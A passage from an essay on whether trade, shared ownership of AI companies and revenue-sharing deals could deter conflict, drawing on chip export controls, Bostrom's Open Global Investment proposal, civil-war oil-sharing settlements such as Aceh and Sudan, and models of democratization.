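Critics of the idea that trade prevents war often cite 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war even though Britain was Germany's largest export market and Lloyd's of London insured German merchant ships. Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern country could no longer profit from conquest.

Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) reply in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the First World War began where economic ties were weakest. Austria-Hungary had closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia had found other customers, so each had less to lose by 1914. The western powers traded much more with each other and had settled several earlier crises peacefully, but they joined this war because of their alliances. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but trade between the United States and China might still not keep them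 out of a war that started over Taiwan, just as trade between Britain and Germany did not keep them out of one that started in the Balkans.

Many people also lost property they owned abroad because of the war. Governments on both sides seized companies owned by enemy citizens, and the United States auctioned off the American business of the German drug maker Bayer. Investments in allied countries were unsafe too. About a quarter of France's foreign investment was in Russia, and French savers lost it when the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's debts in 1918.

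In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed going beyond trade with West Germany by putting both countries' coal and steel production under a common authority. He wanted to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with six members. Its High Authority could fine companies, block mergers and limit production in a crisis. France gained secure access to German coal, and West Germany escaped the special controls that the Allies had imposed on the Ruhr, its industrial heartland.

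France and Germany have not fought since they joined the European Coal and Steel Community, but they had other reasons to stay at peace, including American troops in Europe and a shared fear of the Soviet Union. The Community was closer to power sharing than to shared ownership. Coal and steel companies kept their owners, but the owners and their governments gave it control over some decisions. An earlier, purely commercial arrangement had failed to keep the peace. Steelmakers in Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed in 1926 to divide production among themselves, but Germany invaded the other three countries in 1940.

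### Property as a hostage

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia still owned the money but could not use it. In 2024 the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and repay the loan with income from the frozen assets.

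Russia's reserves abroad did not deter it from invading Ukraine. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said afterward that nobody had foreseen that the reserves would be frozen. A penalty cannot restrain a government that does not expect it. However, Russia had taken some precautions, cutting its holdings of US Treasury securities from about $96 billion to $15 billion in two months of 2018.

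The freeze could strengthen or weaken property abroad as a deterrent. Other governments now have more reason to believe that they would lose their foreign assets if they started a war. But a government that fears losing them even if it stays at peace has a reason to keep less money in the West. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the three years from 2022 to 2024.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why economic ties often give one side far more power than the other. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut other countries off. Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, SWIFT gave the United States information about suspected terrorists'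 payments, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A Chinese stake in American AI companies would put China in a similarly weak position, because the United States has authority over the companies, most of their data centers and the courts that would hear any complaint. The United States could threaten to seize the stake, and China could make a comparable threat only if Americans owned similar property in China or needed something that only China could supply. China has one such source of leverage, since it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of them in 2025 during a dispute over tariffs and technology controls. That autumn the two governments suspended some of their measures against each other, so mutual dependence seems to have helped bring about a truce. But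 a government that relies on a rival's exports has a strong incentive to find other suppliers.

### Dependence on chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so both American and Chinese industry would suffer if a war stopped its factories. Some people in Taiwan call this dependence a "silicon shield". AI companies would be among the first affected. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus described conflict or a blockade in the Taiwan Strait as a risk that could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

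The shield protects Taiwan less if China cannot get the best chips even in peacetime, and American policy has been moving in that direction. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. "Significant" means roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips or more, and data centers that work together as one system count as one. The rule gave data centers that already served such customers 90 days to obtain a license. To stop smuggling, it also requires licenses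 for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Ten months earlier, in January, the same bureau had loosened its policy. It agreed to consider some sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. On Copeland's theory, such reversals are harmful in themselves, because Chinese companies cannot count on future supplies even when the current policy is generous.

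The new rule may well slow Chinese AI development, a serious benefit to those who fear a close race. It also reduces what China would lose if someone destroyed the data centers it had been renting. Some of the deterrent remains because China's wider economy still uses many Taiwanese chips, but a government deciding whether to sabotage its rival's AI program would give more weight to the chips it had already lost.

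### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is the most developed proposal for shared ownership. Under this model, private companies would build AGI within rules set by their home government, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies. In the paper's fullest example, one American company leads, and even strategic rivals may buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Anyone might be able to buy a share with one vote, while shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI.

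Bostrom gives three reasons to prefer an AGI company open to outside investors over a government project or a new international body. Countries already have laws and customs that protect property, and these may hold up better than institutions invented for AGI. Powerful people who had invested in the company would have a personal reason to oppose its confiscation. And a rival that could share in the profits and the votes would have an alternative to racing or sabotage.

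To guard against confiscation, he suggests that the company could use the legal devices with which multinational corporations protect themselves. American leaders could also repeatedly promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalize it or impose punitive taxes. And the company could spread its data centers over several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word, as they could with chips held in escrow. This last measure is probably the strongest, because it does not rely on the American government to restrain itself.

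Bostrom concedes that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, even if they trusted the United States to respect their property. The American government could still forbid the company to export its best systems, which would leave other countries rich from dividends but militarily exposed. He thinks shared ownership might make rivals' projects somewhat smaller or less urgent, and could tip the balance toward restraint if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. In the preamble to a later version, he says he does not have very high conviction in the model and developed it so that people could compare it with other options.

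One part of the proposal seems likely to undermine the reassurance it offers. Governments could help the leading company get far ahead by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. Chinese investors would then be buying shares in a company whose lead depended partly on holding Chinese companies back.

Shared ownership could also weaken the threat of sabotage where that threat is useful. MAIM deters a dangerous project only if rivals are willing to sabotage it, and a state that owned a fifth of the project would have a reason to hesitate.

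### Who can own AI companies

Bostrom described the situation in June 2025 as a partial version of his model, because anyone could buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, and friendly foreign investors could probably negotiate stakes in private developers. In 2026 more of the industry went public, but largely without Chinese investors. In June, *China investors being shut out* (Business Times, 2026) reported that SpaceX, which also develops AI, had excluded investors in China and Hong Kong from its initial public offering, and that OpenAI was likely to do the same. *‘China follows Musk very closely’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese space companies were preparing their own share offerings as a counterweight.

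Anthropic's listing in November followed the same pattern. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong could not take part. Several banks refused their orders, citing American rules on trade in defense products. Even in friendly countries, many investors got no shares. CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026) reported that more than half of about 1,200 institutions, including most of the European ones, received none. But CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, would keep the stake it held before the listing.

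The reported exclusion applied to the offering. Now that the shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, the government would find it harder to keep a Chinese investor from buying a few. A stake large enough to deter sabotage would be more difficult to buy, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body, can block foreigners from acquiring control of a company and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also limit their votes and their access to information. A Chinese state fund would have very little chance of getting approval for the 20 percent stake in Bostrom's example.

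Foreigners who do manage to buy shares have little control over what happens to their investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The American government can also badly damage a company without confiscating anything. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had taken its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic restored them once the government lifted the restrictions, but Zhou notes that the company warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return and last longer.

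Chinese companies also cannot easily come to depend on Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic had barred businesses with majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they operated.

Foreigners can invest in some Chinese AI developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades in New York and Hong Kong, and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Chinese law limits foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so Alibaba's foreign shareholders own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls some of Alibaba's Chinese operations only through contracts. Their claim on those operations depends on Chinese authorities continuing to tolerate the arrangement. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 also forbids Americans to buy stakes in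 Chinese companies that develop the largest models, except through publicly traded shares.

### Companies with the same owners

Shared ownership is much more extensive within the United States. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in Anthropic, its competitor, at the time of Anthropic's listing. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Large index funds own shares in nearly every listed technology company.

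In theory, shared ownership could slow a race. A shareholder who owns equal parts of two rivals gains nothing when one takes business from the other, and loses if their haste causes a disaster. In the example of two equal rivals, the companies would stop racing once each one's managers valued a dollar of the other's profit at least about half as much as a dollar of their own. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) calculated what this fraction would be for large American companies if managers served their shareholders' whole portfolios. The calculated fraction rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to 0.7 in 2017.

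Economists disagree about whether managers behave this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied American airline routes from 2001 to 2014 and estimated that shared shareholders raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. To test whether shared ownership caused the increase, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with ticket prices. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the data and found no such effect. The measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, and they traced the link with prices to the market shares. Backus and colleagues also tested the theory on breakfast cereals and found that prices fitted ordinary competition better than cooperation among companies with the same owners.

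Decisions about whether to enter a market may be a better guide to an AI race than prices. Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol studied generic drug makers deciding whether to compete with a brand-name drug that was losing patent protection. When common ownership between the generic and brand-name companies was one standard deviation higher, the generic company was 9 to 13 percent less likely to enter. This suggests that shared owners can make companies less likely to compete with each other, though a generic drug maker gives up much less by staying out of one market than an AI company would by falling behind.

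The law is also an obstacle. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three fund managers had used their holdings in competing coal companies to reduce those companies' output. Shareholders who pressed AI companies to slow down together could face a similar accusation, even if their motive was safety.

The direction of ownership also matters. Google has a reason to want Anthropic to do well because it owns a stake in the company, but that stake gives Anthropic no reason to care about Google's profits. Anthropic's founders would still decide how fast to move and would still gain by getting ahead.

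## What peace settlements and oil-revenue deals show

Many civil wars have ended with a promise to divide future income, often from oil, gas or minerals. These deals provide the largest body of evidence on bargains like the one proposed for AI. Armed rivals agree to share money that nobody has earned yet, and no court can make the stronger side pay. The rebels usually have to disarm too, so they are weaker when the payments fall due than when they signed. Powell thinks this kind of shift in power causes wars.

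The political scientist Barbara Walter made this problem central to research on civil wars in 1997. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019) cites her finding that negotiated settlements ended 20 percent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. Two states can sign a treaty and keep their armies, but rebels have to give theirs up and live under the government they fought. *Committing to Peace* (Walter 2002) argues that carrying out an agreement is harder than reaching one, because each side fears that the other will take advantage of its demobilization. Kane also cites a count in which 58 percent of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011 stopped the violence for at least five years.

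### Whether sharing wealth keeps the peace

Civil war researchers count a division of oil revenue as economic "power sharing" even if it gives the recipients no say in decisions. Bell (2018) also includes arrangements in which regional governments help manage the economy. Studies of economic power sharing therefore mix what the AI debate calls benefit sharing with the sharing of control.

Caroline Hartzell's chapter in *What Do We Know about Civil Wars* (Mason and Mitchell, 2016) gives figures for the 127 civil wars that ended between 1945 and 2006. Fifty-three of the settlements promised political power sharing, such as guaranteed cabinet posts, 47 promised military power sharing, such as a merged army, and only 29 promised economic power sharing.

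Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They used survival analysis, which estimates how a settlement's features affect how long it lasts. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement combined more of the four kinds of sharing (political, military, territorial and economic). When they tested each kind separately in 2005, they found statistically significant effects for military and territorial sharing but not for political or economic sharing. With only 38 settlements, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of economic sharing.

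In *Sharing the Wealth*, Binningsbø and Rustad (2012) examined specific ways of managing natural resources in more postwar societies than earlier studies had covered. They found that governments are more likely to share wealth after wars over natural resources, but did not find that sharing it made peace last after those wars. They suggest that other factors may matter more, or that governments design and carry out wealth-sharing policies badly.

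Promising money and paying it may also have different effects. *The Power-Sharing Event Dataset (PSED)* (Ottmann and Vüllers, 2014) records what governments promised rebels in every peace agreement signed between 1989 and 2006, and what those governments did over the next five years. According to Hartzell, in Ottmann and Vüllers's first analysis of these data, promises of military, economic and territorial sharing all reduced the risk of another war, but when they looked at promises and practice together, carrying out economic sharing increased that risk.

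This could mean that rebels spend the money on weapons, that payments give the two sides something new to quarrel about, or that governments pay most reliably where they most fear an attack. Researchers cannot easily tell from the data which explanation is right. Once they take political and military provisions into account, there is no consistent evidence that sharing wealth keeps the peace by itself.

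### Monitors and outside guarantees

The evidence is stronger for terms that make it harder to return to fighting. In *Fostering Peace After Civil War* (2009), Mattes and Savun studied 48 civil-war settlements from 1945 to 2005 and divided their terms into two groups. Some reduce each side's fear of being cheated, while others make it harder to fight again. The second group reduced the chance of another war. According to Kane, the most effective terms were separating the two armies, sealing borders and withdrawing foreign forces. Among the terms that reduce fear, Mattes and Savun found political power sharing the most promising, although Hartzell and Hoddie had found no clear effect of it. In a 2010 study of 51 agreements, Mattes and Savun found that war was less likely to resume when the parties reported their military strength and outsiders checked the reports.

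Walter's own remedy was a guarantee from an outside power. She studied 41 civil wars and ranked guarantees as weak (a public promise), moderate (at least 500 troops) or strong (at least 10,000 troops). Settlements succeeded more often with a guarantee, especially a strong one. *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999) counts a settlement as successful only if all the combatants drafted the treaty together, the opposition survived as an organization, and the war stopped for at least five years.

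Several later studies also found that guarantees help. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2014) estimated that increasing the number of United Nations troops in an ongoing civil war from zero to 10,000 reduces battlefield violence by about 70 percent. No comparable study has found that sharing revenue has so large an effect.

### Where governments sign deals

All these comparisons could mislead, because governments and rebels do not sign agreements at random. Suppose that a deal lowers the chance of renewed war by 20 percentage points, but the two sides sign deals only in countries where that chance would otherwise be 70 percent. In the other countries, the chance is 30 percent. Half the countries with deals would then return to war, compared with 30 percent of those without, so deals would appear to raise the risk of war even though they lower it.

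Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, studied more than 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020 and found that countries were more likely to sign one when forecasts of violence were worse. When the forecast risk of violence was about average, almost no country signed within three months. At the highest forecast intensity, about 6 percent did. Mueller and Rauh therefore compared countries that signed with countries that had a similar forecast but did not sign, and measured how violence changed in each group.

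In the year after a comprehensive agreement, the share of months with any deadly violence was about 14 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the number of deaths fell by roughly half. For all power-sharing agreements, the share of violent months fell by about 9 points, though this estimate was less certain. Almost 90 percent of the agreements did not end the violence completely. These estimates include the effects of any aid or peacekeepers that arrived at the same time, and they do not show how much of the improvement came from sharing money.

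Other methods give similar results. Hartzell reports that simple comparisons can make power sharing look harmful, but work by Julian Wucherpfennig found that it helps once the analysis accounts for how conflict affects the decision to share power. Wucherpfennig notes in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* that earlier studies paid limited attention to this problem.

Research on guarantees could have the opposite bias, because foreign governments may prefer to send troops where they already expect peace to hold. Walter therefore looked closely at the 17 wars in her data where the two sides had negotiated. She found that whether they carried out their agreements depended directly on the arrival and departure of outside forces. This makes it less likely that the guarantors were only choosing easy cases, though 17 wars is a small sample.

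### Aceh

The clearest success among the oil and gas deals was in Aceh, an Indonesian province at the northern tip of Sumatra. The Free Aceh Movement began fighting for independence in 1976, and the war killed around 15,000 people. One grievance was that most of the income from Aceh's natural gas went to the central government in Jakarta. In 2001 Indonesia passed a law that let the province keep 70 percent of its oil and gas revenue for several years. The rebels had not agreed to the law and kept fighting, and the government declared martial law in 2003.

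In August 2005, eight months after a tsunami devastated the province, the two sides signed a peace agreement in Helsinki. It again gave Aceh 70 percent of the revenue, but this time as part of a much larger bargain. The rebels gave up their demand for independence and handed over 840 weapons in stages, while Indonesia withdrew many of its soldiers and police. The agreement let Aceh's people form local political parties, and a former rebel won the election for governor in 2006. Unarmed monitors from Europe and Southeast Asia supervised the disarmament, and the agreement allowed outside auditors to check the revenue accounts.

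The same 70 percent share had failed to end the war four years earlier, which shows that a generous share was not enough on its own. But the tsunami and the rebels' military losses had since changed what the two sides wanted, so the comparison does not prove that the other terms made the difference.

Aceh's gas was already running out, and exports of liquefied gas ended in 2014. Most of the money has come from a special fund that Indonesia created by law in 2006. The fund received an amount equal to 2 percent of the national pool of general grants to local governments for 15 years from 2008, and then 1 percent for another five years. By 2022 it had paid Aceh more than 90 trillion rupiah (roughly $7 billion). Aceh was still the poorest province in Sumatra, but the war had not resumed.

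The fund expires in 2027. *Otsus Aceh Berakhir 2027, Pemerintah Kejar Pembahasan Tahun Ini* (Asmaaysi, 2026) reported in August that the government was considering a 2.5 percent fund, possibly with no time limit. *Revisi UU Pemerintahan Aceh Diharapkan Selesai Tahun Ini* (Republika, 2026) reported hopes of revising the law by the end of the year. Indonesia is discussing further payments two decades after the rebels disarmed. It can easily afford them, since the fund has cost less than 0.5 percent of national spending.

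### Sudan

Sudan's government broke a 1972 peace agreement that had given the south its own regional government. After the American company Chevron found oil in the south in 1978, President Jaafar Nimeiri tried to redraw the boundary to put the oil fields in the north. He dissolved the southern government in 1983, and a war began that killed about two million people and lasted until the better-known agreement of 2005. Oil was only one cause, but its discovery gave the government more to gain from breaking the 1972 agreement.

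Under the 2005 agreement, the states that produced oil received 2 percent of the revenue, and the national and southern governments split the rest of the income from southern wells equally. Negotiators had needed to agree on an estimate of how much oil there was, and *Lessons from the management of high-value natural resources* reports that outside experts helped them do so in 2004.

The two sides found it harder to trust each other's figures once the oil was flowing. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2009 that the Sudanese government's figures for some fields were 9 to 26 percent lower than those of the Chinese company operating them. If a government reports only 80 of every 100 dollars it receives, a half share falls from 50 dollars to 40. Global Witness did not prove that officials had cheated, but the south had no good way to find out whether they had.

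The southern government still received roughly $10 billion by 2011. It spent much of the money on its own army, which it had kept. In 2008 Somali pirates captured a ship carrying 33 tanks, apparently bound for southern Sudan. Corruption also took a large share. In 2012 President Salva Kiir wrote to current and former officials about an estimated $4 billion that had gone missing.

The agreement lasted, despite serious fighting in disputed areas, until southerners voted almost unanimously for independence in January 2011. The equal split ended when South Sudan became independent that July. South Sudan then had about three quarters of the oil, but the only export pipelines ran through Sudan. Sudan asked for more than $30 a barrel to carry the oil, and South Sudan offered less than $1. Sudan began to seize oil, and in January 2012 South Sudan stopped production, even though oil provided about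 98 percent of its government's revenue.

The two armies fought over the Heglig oil field in April. In September, South Sudan agreed to pay Sudan fees of around $10 a barrel, plus about $3 billion to partly compensate it for lost revenue, and production resumed in 2013. Each country could hurt the other by stopping the oil. This eventually led them to a deal, but it had not prevented the fighting. Oil also failed to unite South Sudan's own leaders, who began a civil war at the end of 2013.

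### Iraq and the Niger Delta

Under Iraq's 2005 constitution, the country's oil belongs to all its people. The national government must manage existing fields together with the oil-producing regions and distribute the revenue fairly according to population. The constitution is much less clear about new fields, and parliament never passed the law that was supposed to settle the details. National budgets gave the Kurdistan region, which had its own government and army, 17 percent of spending after deductions for national expenses.

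The Kurds signed their own contracts with oil companies and began exporting through a new pipeline to Turkey. Baghdad stopped its budget payments to them in 2014. That December, the Kurds promised to deliver 550,000 barrels a day in return for their share of the budget. The deal collapsed within months, and each side accused the other of delivering less than it had promised. After the Kurds voted for independence in 2017, government troops took back the city of Kirkuk and its oil fields, and the Kurds lost about half their oil output. The next budget cut their share to below 13 percent.

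In 2023 an international arbitration court ruled that Turkey should not have allowed the exports without Baghdad's consent, and the pipeline closed. It reopened in September 2025, after the Kurds agreed to deliver their oil to the national marketing company. The two sides have avoided a full-scale war, but the Kurdish share has depended on who controlled the oil fields, the pipeline and the treasury. The constitution also did little to satisfy many Sunni Arabs. Mueller and Rauh point out that Sunni tribes outside Iraq's first power-sharing agreement later joined an insurgency.

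Nigeria's 1999 constitution gives oil-producing states at least 13 percent of the revenue from their oil, up from 3 percent in the 1990s. Most of these states are in the Niger Delta. By 2006 one of them, Rivers State, had an annual budget of about $1.3 billion, but Human Rights Watch found that local officials were wasting or stealing much of the money meant for schools and clinics. A new armed movement had begun kidnapping oil workers and blowing up pipelines, and at times it shut down around a quarter of the country's oil production.

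In 2009 the government offered the fighters an amnesty. Around 30,000 people eventually joined the program and received 65,000 naira a month, then worth a little over $400, along with job training. Attacks fell and oil production recovered. In 2016 a new government cut the program's budget by about 70 percent. A group called the Niger Delta Avengers attacked pipelines that year, and production fell to its lowest level in decades. The government later restored much of the money.

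The cut was one reason for the new attacks, and the government's prosecution of a former militant leader for fraud was another. But the sequence of events suggests that the payments held off violence only while the money kept coming. Most of the money also went to people who had fought or claimed to have fought, while most residents of the Delta received little. Hartzell cites Denis Tull and Andreas Mehler, who similarly argue that rewarding rebels encourages leaders who were left out to start fighting for a share.

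### What separated success from failure

Aceh's agreement provided for outside audits, whereas Sudan's two governments argued about how much oil there was to share. In the Niger Delta, the central government paid the states, but residents could not trace the money after that. *Managing Resource-related Conflict* (Roy, 2018) offers some broader support for open accounts. It found that, in countries with resources that armed groups can easily loot, peace was more stable where the management of those resources was inclusive and publicly accountable.

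Owning the oil gave limited protection against losing the income from it. South Sudan had most of the oil and Sudan had the pipelines, so each could cut off the other's income. Iraq's Kurds controlled oil fields but needed Turkey's cooperation and money from Baghdad's budget. Aceh depended almost completely on transfers from Jakarta, yet it had the steadiest income of the three. A larger and more varied source of money may therefore be worth more than control over a single field.

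Outside monitors helped in Aceh, where they could settle disputes about disarmament before either side retaliated. Sudan had a large United Nations mission, but the mission monitored troops and had no authority to audit the oil accounts. The Iraqi and Nigerian arrangements had no comparable outside monitors.

It is less clear whether the weaker side should keep the ability to fight. Southern Sudan kept its army and got its referendum, but the army also used money that could have gone to schools and roads. Aceh's rebels gave up their weapons and still received payments. They may have been lucky that their government had little to gain from attacking a province that had dropped its demand for independence. Nigeria's government paid more readily while the fighters could still damage pipelines. These cases suggest that a weak recipient is safest when it asks for something the stronger side can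 easily give and stops threatening what that side cares about most.

### From oil to AI

Most of these agreements followed a war, in which each side had learned something about the other's strength and grown tired of fighting. A deal over AI would have to come before any war, when the United States and China could still disagree sharply about who was ahead. This is some reason to expect such a deal to be less successful than past peace settlements.

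The two powers would have an easier task in another respect, because neither would have to disband its army. Virginia Fortna's study of 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 is a closer comparison on this point. Kane reports that peace lasted longer after ceasefires with outside guarantees, international monitors or buffer zones, but Fortna found no such effect for arms control. However, those ceasefires also followed wars, and most of the countries involved were weak enough for a great power to influence.

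Nobody could guarantee an agreement between the United States and China by sending 10,000 troops. *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (Matanock and Lichtenheld, 2022) describes a debate over whether outsiders secure peace mainly through military coercion or by other means. If it is mainly through coercion, Walter's results offer little help with AI. The unarmed monitors in Aceh are a more useful precedent, because their work depended on both sides wanting a trustworthy account of what the other was doing.

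AI income would be harder to monitor than oil income. An oil field stays where it is, and an inspector can measure the flow through a pipeline and look up the world price. An AI company can move its profits to a foreign subsidiary or count them as income from advertising or cloud computing. If a country owed its rival 30 percent of its AI profits and its companies recorded half of the profits under other headings, the rival would receive only 15 percent of the actual total.

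Aceh's special fund suggests a way around this problem, because its payments depend on a national pool of grants rather than on what one gas field earns. Similarly, a country could promise a fixed share of all its tax revenue. The recipient would not have to prove which income came from AI, and moving profits between parts of a company within the country would not affect the payments. But the country would have to pay even if AI proved disappointing, and companies could still move their profits abroad.

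The discovery of oil in southern Sudan shows another danger, which is probably greater for AI. A promise that seems affordable today may become very expensive if AI turns out to be far more valuable than expected. Kane cites research by Ramzi Badran that found war less likely to resume after agreements with more detailed terms, including procedures for settling disputes and renegotiating. An AI agreement could schedule renegotiations in advance, although a country that had become dominant would have less reason to compromise in them.

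According to Hartzell, settlements with power sharing are more likely to fail in their first few years, and their benefits grow over time. Indonesia has had two decades to build a record of paying Aceh. If AI changed the balance of power within a few years, the parties would have to rely on each other when such agreements are weakest.

The lesson that applies best to AI is that sharing revenue works as part of a wider settlement. The United States could offer China a large share of its AI income without easing China's fears for its security, much as Indonesia offered Aceh 70 percent of the province's oil and gas revenue in 2001 while the war went on. The payments might also make matters worse, since China could spend them on its own AI program, as southern Sudan spent its oil money on tanks. Any payments would have to come with limits on dangerous projects and inspectors to check compliance.

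## Whether sharing wealth prevents seizures of power at home

Rulers have often promised their citizens money to keep them from revolting, but like governments that signed deals with rebels, they could stop paying once the danger had passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), uses this problem to explain why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, even though the new voters were likely to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution, and that a promise of money alone would not have prevented one.

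### Promises that lapse when the danger passes

In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that cannot vote. The poor could gain by revolting in some periods, perhaps during a depression or after a lost war, but would get nothing from a revolt in others. At the start of each period, everyone learns which kind it is. The elite then either extend the vote permanently or keep power and set a tax, whose proceeds everyone shares equally. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth.

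The elite pay nothing in periods when the poor have no reason to revolt. When revolt threatens, they would rather pay than lose everything, but the amount they can pay is limited because people switch to untaxed work at home if taxes are too high. Suppose the poor can receive at most 10 per period, and revolt is possible in one period out of five. They would then average only 2 per period. If a revolt would be worth 6 per period to them, these payments cannot prevent it. Giving the poor the vote can prevent it, because a poor majority would give itself 10 in every period.

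More exactly, when the threat arises, the promise is worth T(1 − b(1 − q)) per period, where T is the largest transfer, q is the chance that revolt is possible in any period, and b is how much people value the next period relative to this one. If b is 1, the promise is worth qT, which is the 2 in the example. If b is 0.9, it is worth 2.8, because the first payment comes immediately and people value later payments less.

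The formula implies that a stronger opposition can make democracy less likely. In the example, patient people would accept payments without the vote if revolt were possible in more than six periods out of ten, because the elite would then have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. They also consider strategies in which the poor can punish the elite for breaking promises. Payments then prevent revolt in more cases, but still fail if threats of revolt are too rare.

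The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. France's rulers took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson allowed for coups in later work, in which the rich may overthrow a democracy that taxes them heavily. The poor cannot prevent this by promising lower taxes, because they could raise taxes again once the danger had passed. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

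### What happened when elites felt threatened

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major electoral reform, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the second reform, in 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War came in between. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent by 1900.

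Such cases cannot show how much the fear of revolution mattered, because nobody recorded it directly. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) estimated it from revolutions abroad, which could inspire radicals and alarm rulers in nearby countries. In Europe from 1820 to 1938, one more revolutionary event was associated with a 2-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighboring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report a similar pattern in Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

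Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, looked more closely at Britain. In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers took part in more than 2,800 disturbances known as the Swing riots. Most happened between two general elections, the second of which was effectively a referendum on reform. Each additional riot within 10 kilometers of a constituency raised the share of its seats won by pro-reform candidates by about 0.47 percentage points. Their average share rose from 43 to 57 percent between the elections, and by this estimate the riots account for about 5 points of the rise. Other methods give larger figures. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them, so they were probably not just concentrated in places that already favored reform.

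But the Swing rioters did not get the vote. The 1832 reform increased the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, mostly by adding people with property. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in their basic model, extending the vote guarantees the poor nothing if they remain a minority of voters. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model could explain gradual reform. The Swing riots are good evidence that fear can produce reform, but weaker evidence that elites extended the vote to make their promises to the poor believable.

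Members of Parliament may also have responded to different pressures than voters did. The reform bill passed a crucial vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that petitions and peaceful campaigning influenced this vote more than violence did. Urban unrest had some effect, but rural riots had none. Some members also supported the bill because they expected to benefit from it.

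### Other routes to democracy

In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels argue that Acemoglu and Robinson are wrong about who drives democratization. They think it comes mainly from newly rich groups, such as industrialists, who want protection from a government that could seize their property. As these groups get richer, they have more to protect and a better chance of winning a fight with the old elite.

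In data going back to 1850, they found that a country near the top of the range of income inequality was four to six times as likely to democratize in a given year as one near the bottom. Inequality in the countryside made democratization eight to twelve times less likely. Neither effect was statistically significant once they controlled for both country and year. They found no support for a later prediction by Acemoglu and Robinson that democratization is most likely at middling levels of inequality.

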